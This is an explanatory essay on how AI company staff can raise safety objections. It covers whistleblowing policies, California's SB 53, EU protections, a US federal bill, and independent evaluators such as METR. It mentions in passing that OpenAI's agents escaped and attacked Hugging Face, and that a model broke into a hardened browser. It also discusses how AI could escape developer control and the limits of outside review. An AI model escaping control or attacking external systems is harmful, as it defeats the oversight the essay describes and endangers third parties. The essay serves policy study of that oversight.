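The fourth request is the hardest for a company to grant, because somebody has to decide when the other routes have failed. They clearly have failed if a manager suppresses a report of fraud. In the researcher's case, though, specialists might read her objection carefully, the board might discuss it, and the company might still release the model. She would think the process had reached the wrong answer, while her employer would think it had worked. If losing the argument counted as failure, any employee who disagreed with a release could publish the company's confidential test results, but if it did not, the fourth request would not protect her.

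### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. It asks for two levels of openness. At the first, a company publishes its reporting policy. At the second, it also publishes how often people use the reporting system, how many do so anonymously, what happens to their reports and how many suffer retaliation.

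The campaign's main evidence comes from financial whistleblowing. According to AIWI, 75 percent of successful cases in 2021 at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, came from people who had first reported inside their company, as did 95 percent of the retaliation cases the regulator documented. If both figures described the same group, those who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. The figures cover different groups, so this is only a rough guide. Part of the difference also arises because a company cannot punish an informant it doesn't know about. AI staff still have reason to find out how a channel works before they use it, which they can't do if the policy is hard to find or vague.

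OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy after the row over its exit agreements in 2024. AIWI sent it a detailed critique of that version and judged that the 2026 policy fully or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations. But OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the critique arrived. AIWI praised Anthropic as the first AI company to publish its policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That praise is a little generous, because California had passed a law on AI whistleblowers less than three months earlier.

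Other companies were less welcoming. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told the news outlet Transformer that an AI company he would not name had sent a cease-and-desist letter about the campaign. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer when asked whether they would publish their policies.

No company has reached the second level. The campaign page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, rated six developers and found none that published outcomes, and OpenAI's 2026 policy gives no figures either. Anthropic has informally given METR some information about use of its channel and has promised to monitor its own compliance with its new policy. No public figures show how many safety objections staff at these companies have made, how many changed a decision, or how long the answers took. For the NRC, there is at least a rough yearly count of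 formal objections.

Evidence on whether employees trust internal reporting systems is also weak. The campaign's organisers say that many of the insiders they interviewed did not know, understand or trust their employer's system. They give no numbers, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually worried. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on governance and accountability in July 2026. The best received a B and four received an F, but these grades cannot show whether an employee who objected to a release got a fair hearing.

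### Secrecy and speed

The companies have real reasons for keeping objections private. Transformer reports that executives fear staff will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, or make the company impossible to manage. A thorough objection to a model like Astra might also explain how the model broke into a hardened browser, which would be useful to an attacker. And staff may argue more freely in a meeting if they don't expect a colleague to publish the notes. When OpenAI defended the firings in October, it said its work depends on "a high degree of trust".

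They also have a case for deciding quickly. In a company with thousands of employees, at least one will probably object to each major release. If each objection stopped the launch until a panel had reported, one determined employee could delay any model for months while competitors released theirs. OpenAI asks staff who lose an argument to consider whether the company made the decision in good faith and after real debate, and adds that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

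Critics reply that secrecy also hides bad decisions. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that a company left to police itself "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". As AIWI's founder he has a stake in this, but he can point to OpenAI's conduct after its agents escaped. The company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked.

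The case for secrecy is strongest for the technical contents of an objection. It is much weaker for the reporting policy, which contains no trade secrets, and for yearly totals of objections and outcomes. The need for speed also doesn't explain why the researcher should get no reasons, because her objection need not delay the release. She could write two pages, the company could attach them to the document its leaders sign to approve the release, and whoever signs could add a paragraph explaining why they disagree. This is roughly how the NRC's non-concurrence process works, and it might take an afternoon at a company that can test and release a model in 27 days.

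## Legal protection and outside review for AI safety staff

An AI company can change its reporting policy at any time, so safety staff who expect trouble with their employer may want legal protection. California and the European Union both offer some, but the protection depends on what the employee reports.

A second hypothetical employee, an analyst, finds that his company lied when it announced that its new model refuses 95 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks. In his tests, the model refused 60 percent. He has wrongdoing to report, whereas the researcher who objects to her company's release only disputes how much risk is acceptable.

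### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The law gives special protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who assesses these risks qualifies, but an engineer who only makes training run faster probably doesn't.

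A covered employee can report two things. One is a violation of SB 53. The other is a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, and here nobody need have broken a rule. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three kinds:

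- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

Because the definition requires a "single incident", it would not cover a chatbot that contributed to a hundred separate deaths over a year. A radiation law with the same test would also exclude 16,000 extra cancers spread across a country.

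The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, so she can be protected even if she is wrong. But this part of the law covers her only if she reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or private evaluators. Tomek Korbak, the OpenAI researcher who says the company fired him over his contact with METR, probably could not have relied on it for those conversations, even if his account is right.

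Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. They must also share the reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. This is more than OpenAI's policy promises staff who raise a safety concern. But directors who see objections only once a quarter may not learn of an objection to a release until after it has happened.

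Anyone who believes "in good faith" that there is a danger can use the internal channel, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported fear could therefore use the channel and have no protection under this section if her manager guessed who she was.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and has to show only that her report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must also consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees if she wins.

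This rule would make retaliation easier to prove in cases like that of the OpenAI safety executive fired in January 2026, but it probably would not have helped her. Sayidali and colleagues report that her concerns included child safety, which is very different from the law's three kinds of catastrophe.

### How SB 53 treats the two employees

The analyst has a good case because SB 53 forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. The company may answer that the statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith, which would be a defence to a fine. The analyst would still be protected if he had reasonable cause to think otherwise.

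He would not need to be a safety specialist to be protected. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff, that an older California law protects any employee in the state who tells the government or a manager about a suspected violation of a state or federal statute. Since SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework, the older law also covers reports of such breaches.

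The researcher has no violation to report, so she must show a specific and substantial danger. The law sets no minimum probability. If she has good evidence of a 1 in 10 chance that the model will help someone kill thousands of people, a court would probably accept that the danger is substantial. But if the company puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, and she accepts that figure but thinks it is still too high, the company can reply that so small a chance is not a substantial danger. To decide whether she was protected, the judge would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is what she and her employer disagree about. The company could also argue that it had already published the estimate, so her report disclosed only her opinion.

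The law could easily have been narrower, since a state working group's draft report had seemed to suggest protecting warnings about lawful risks only when a company had violated its own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. They pointed to laws that base protection on how serious and likely a danger is. The federal law for government whistleblowers, for instance, protects someone who reasonably believes there is a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

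SB 53 took that approach to warnings about danger, but its fines still create some of the incentive they feared. A large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, and a vague framework is harder to breach. But each fine is small, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

A company can also legally weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak and the two colleagues fired with him worried that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denied. If a company openly retreated from such a commitment, its staff would have a grievance but probably no violation to report.

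Even if a court agreed that the researcher's report was protected, SB 53 would protect only her job. It gives the attorney general no power to block a release. Starting in January 2027, the law requires the attorney general to publish an anonymized yearly summary of reports from covered employees. That may be the first public count of safety complaints from AI staff, though it will omit objections that never reached the state.

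### European protection and the AI Office

AI developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, while Meta declined and has to show compliance in other ways. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive gives workers rights against retaliation. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the directive began to protect reports about the AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Code since the same month.

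The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats a rule's purpose. It would probably cover the analyst, especially if his company had given regulators the same false figure. The researcher would have to argue that accepting so much risk defeats the purpose of the AI Act, and her employer would say it had assessed and managed the risk as the Act requires.

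The Code suits her better. Signatories promise to let staff challenge decisions about risk and to give their risk teams adequate resources. They also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about "systemic risks stemming from their models", if the person has reasonable grounds to believe it. She could send the AI Office her employer's test results and her reasons for wanting a delay without accusing anyone of a breach. But her protection would depend on the company's promise, which the Commission enforces. If her employer dismissed her, she might have to wait for the Commission to act, whereas the analyst could bring his own claim under the Directive.

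The AI Office, the European Commission's centre for AI regulation, opened an online reporting tool at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies are among those who can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, a secure inbox lets them track a report's progress and answer questions anonymously.

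For its first eight months, the tool accepted reports that the Directive did not yet protect, so anonymity was the main safeguard. Anonymity will still matter to many staff, because the Directive's protection depends on having a contract governed by EU law, which most employees in San Francisco don't have. Google DeepMind's staff in London fall outside both systems, since Britain has left the EU and SB 53's special protection is for employees based in California. They have to rely on British whistleblowing law.

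### The federal bill and the nuclear precedent

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report AI-related violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

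The researcher could use the last of these more easily than SB 53's test, because the bill doesn't require 50 casualties or a single incident. She would still have to show that her employer's response was inappropriate, and the company would cite its tests and safeguards as its response. The analyst would need to show that the lie broke a federal law or hid a danger.

Congress had not settled the matter by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged it to expand the current proposals. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, published at the end of November, Stanton (2026) described American AI legislation as largely stalled. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. California's SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it, so a federal AI law that replaced state rules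 without protecting whistleblowers could leave staff with less protection than they have now.

Nuclear workers have had federal protection since 1978, two years after Robert Pollard resigned from the NRC. It is now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, and a complaint goes through these steps:

1. The worker complains to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, part of the Labor Department, within 180 days of the retaliation.
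2. The agency investigates, and can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages.
3. Either side can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, then appeal to the department's review board and to a federal appeals court.
4. If the department has not reached a final decision within a year, and the worker did not cause the delay, the worker can take the case to a federal trial court.

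The rules of proof for nuclear workers are much the same as those in SB 53. But a California AI employee can go straight to court and ask for a temporary order, while a nuclear worker normally goes to an agency first.

Section 211 protects workers who report an alleged violation of the nuclear laws, refuse to take part in one, or testify about those laws. A health physicist who says that a lawful dose is too high has not alleged a violation. The physicist might still be protected when testifying to Congress, because the section covers testimony about a provision, or a proposed provision, of the nuclear laws. If the section had existed in 1969, Gofman and Tamplin could have argued that it covered their appearance before Muskie's subcommittee, but not their talk in San Francisco. Their employment by the University of California would not have excluded them under today's version, which extends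 to contractors at the national laboratories.

SB 53 has no similar clause on testimony, although Congress may count as a "federal authority". Such a clause in a federal AI law would let the researcher tell a committee that the legal standard was too weak, without having to prove that her employer had broken it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside reviewer could consider the researcher's argument without her having to become a whistleblower. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed requiring companies to submit their most advanced models for testing by government agencies or government-licensed organisations. Companies would also have to give outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to their safety practices.

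Amodei also wants companies to assess the risk whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. After following a defined procedure, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". His other proposals would limit how fast AI can improve its successors and how fast the whole industry advances.

The power to block matters most when the dispute is over how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires a company to tell the truth and follow its own framework, but lets the company decide how much risk is too much. Under Amodei's plan, officials would make that decision, so a researcher who thought the risk was too high could win the argument even if her employer had been truthful and followed its framework.

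Anthropic has begun a voluntary version of the second proposal. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

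Outside reviewers can do more if they are inside the company early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but the order of events supports it.

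The EU's Code already requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators for new frontier models, unless a model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. It recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access before release. Those four weeks are about as long as the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release.

The first results from Anthropic show the value and limits of such access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not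 discuss.

This is a serious loss, because METR also says that much of the hidden evidence could be read in more than one way. The dissents in BEIR III were useful because other specialists could check the disputed step. Readers of METR's assessment have to trust its judgment on the points where another expert might disagree. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing", because an auditor compares a company's claims with a standard, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If she is right, an evaluator's report is closer to an expert opinion than to an audit, and the evidence behind it needs to be public so that other experts can check it.

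*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it has too few staff and its only authority over Anthropic is what Anthropic chooses to give it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them.

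The point about authority is correct. The social ties are a reason for caution, but they have not stopped METR from disagreeing publicly with Anthropic. METR published its view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's threshold for automated research, which differed from Anthropic's conclusion.

METR's role may also be too narrow for the researcher. In September Amodei described the evaluators' job as checking that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess whether models and training methods are safe. An evaluator who only checked compliance would tell her that the company had followed its rules. She needs one who is allowed to say that the rules accept too much risk. Her employer also needs to confirm in writing that she may show the evaluator her evidence.

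### Who would control the reviewers

Critics suspect that Amodei's rules would mainly help the leading companies. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of its own regulation. Karpf (2026), who wants regulation, had earlier made a related objection to Amodei's September plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow, and thinks Amodei should have less power over the result.

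Two parts of the plan could protect leading companies. Testing and licensing cost a small developer roughly as much as a large one, though a revenue threshold like SB 53's would deal with much of that problem. A limit on the industry's speed could also keep the companies in their present order. This is harder to avoid, since any speed limit favours whoever is ahead when it begins.

Anthropic has accepted some delays to its own work. It waits 14 days before using each new model for research on later models, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January. These delays suggest that the plan is not only a commercial tactic, but good intentions do not qualify a company to design its own supervision. Amodei presents the plan as an early outline, so legislators can keep the outside review and change who runs it. They have other drafts to work from, including a bipartisan House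 bill of July 2026 that proposes audits of frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who publishes | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Voters | The state | The attorney general, as yearly totals | Nobody, under SB 53 |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The EU | Updates go privately to the person who reported | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
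| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Anthropic |
| Testers under Amodei's plan | The government, directly or by licence | Unclear for licensed testers | Companies would disclose serious incidents | The government |

The least settled question is who would pay licensed testers. If developers could choose and pay their own, a tester that often recommended delay would lose customers to one that seldom did. Legislators could avoid this by having a public agency assign the testers and collect the fees.

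The AI Office is the only official body in the table that both takes evidence from staff and belongs to an institution with power over a release. That institution, the European Commission, also wants Europe to have a strong AI industry, so the Office's independence will depend on how it uses that power.

The American plan depends on Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Without a law, Anthropic can still end METR's access at any time.
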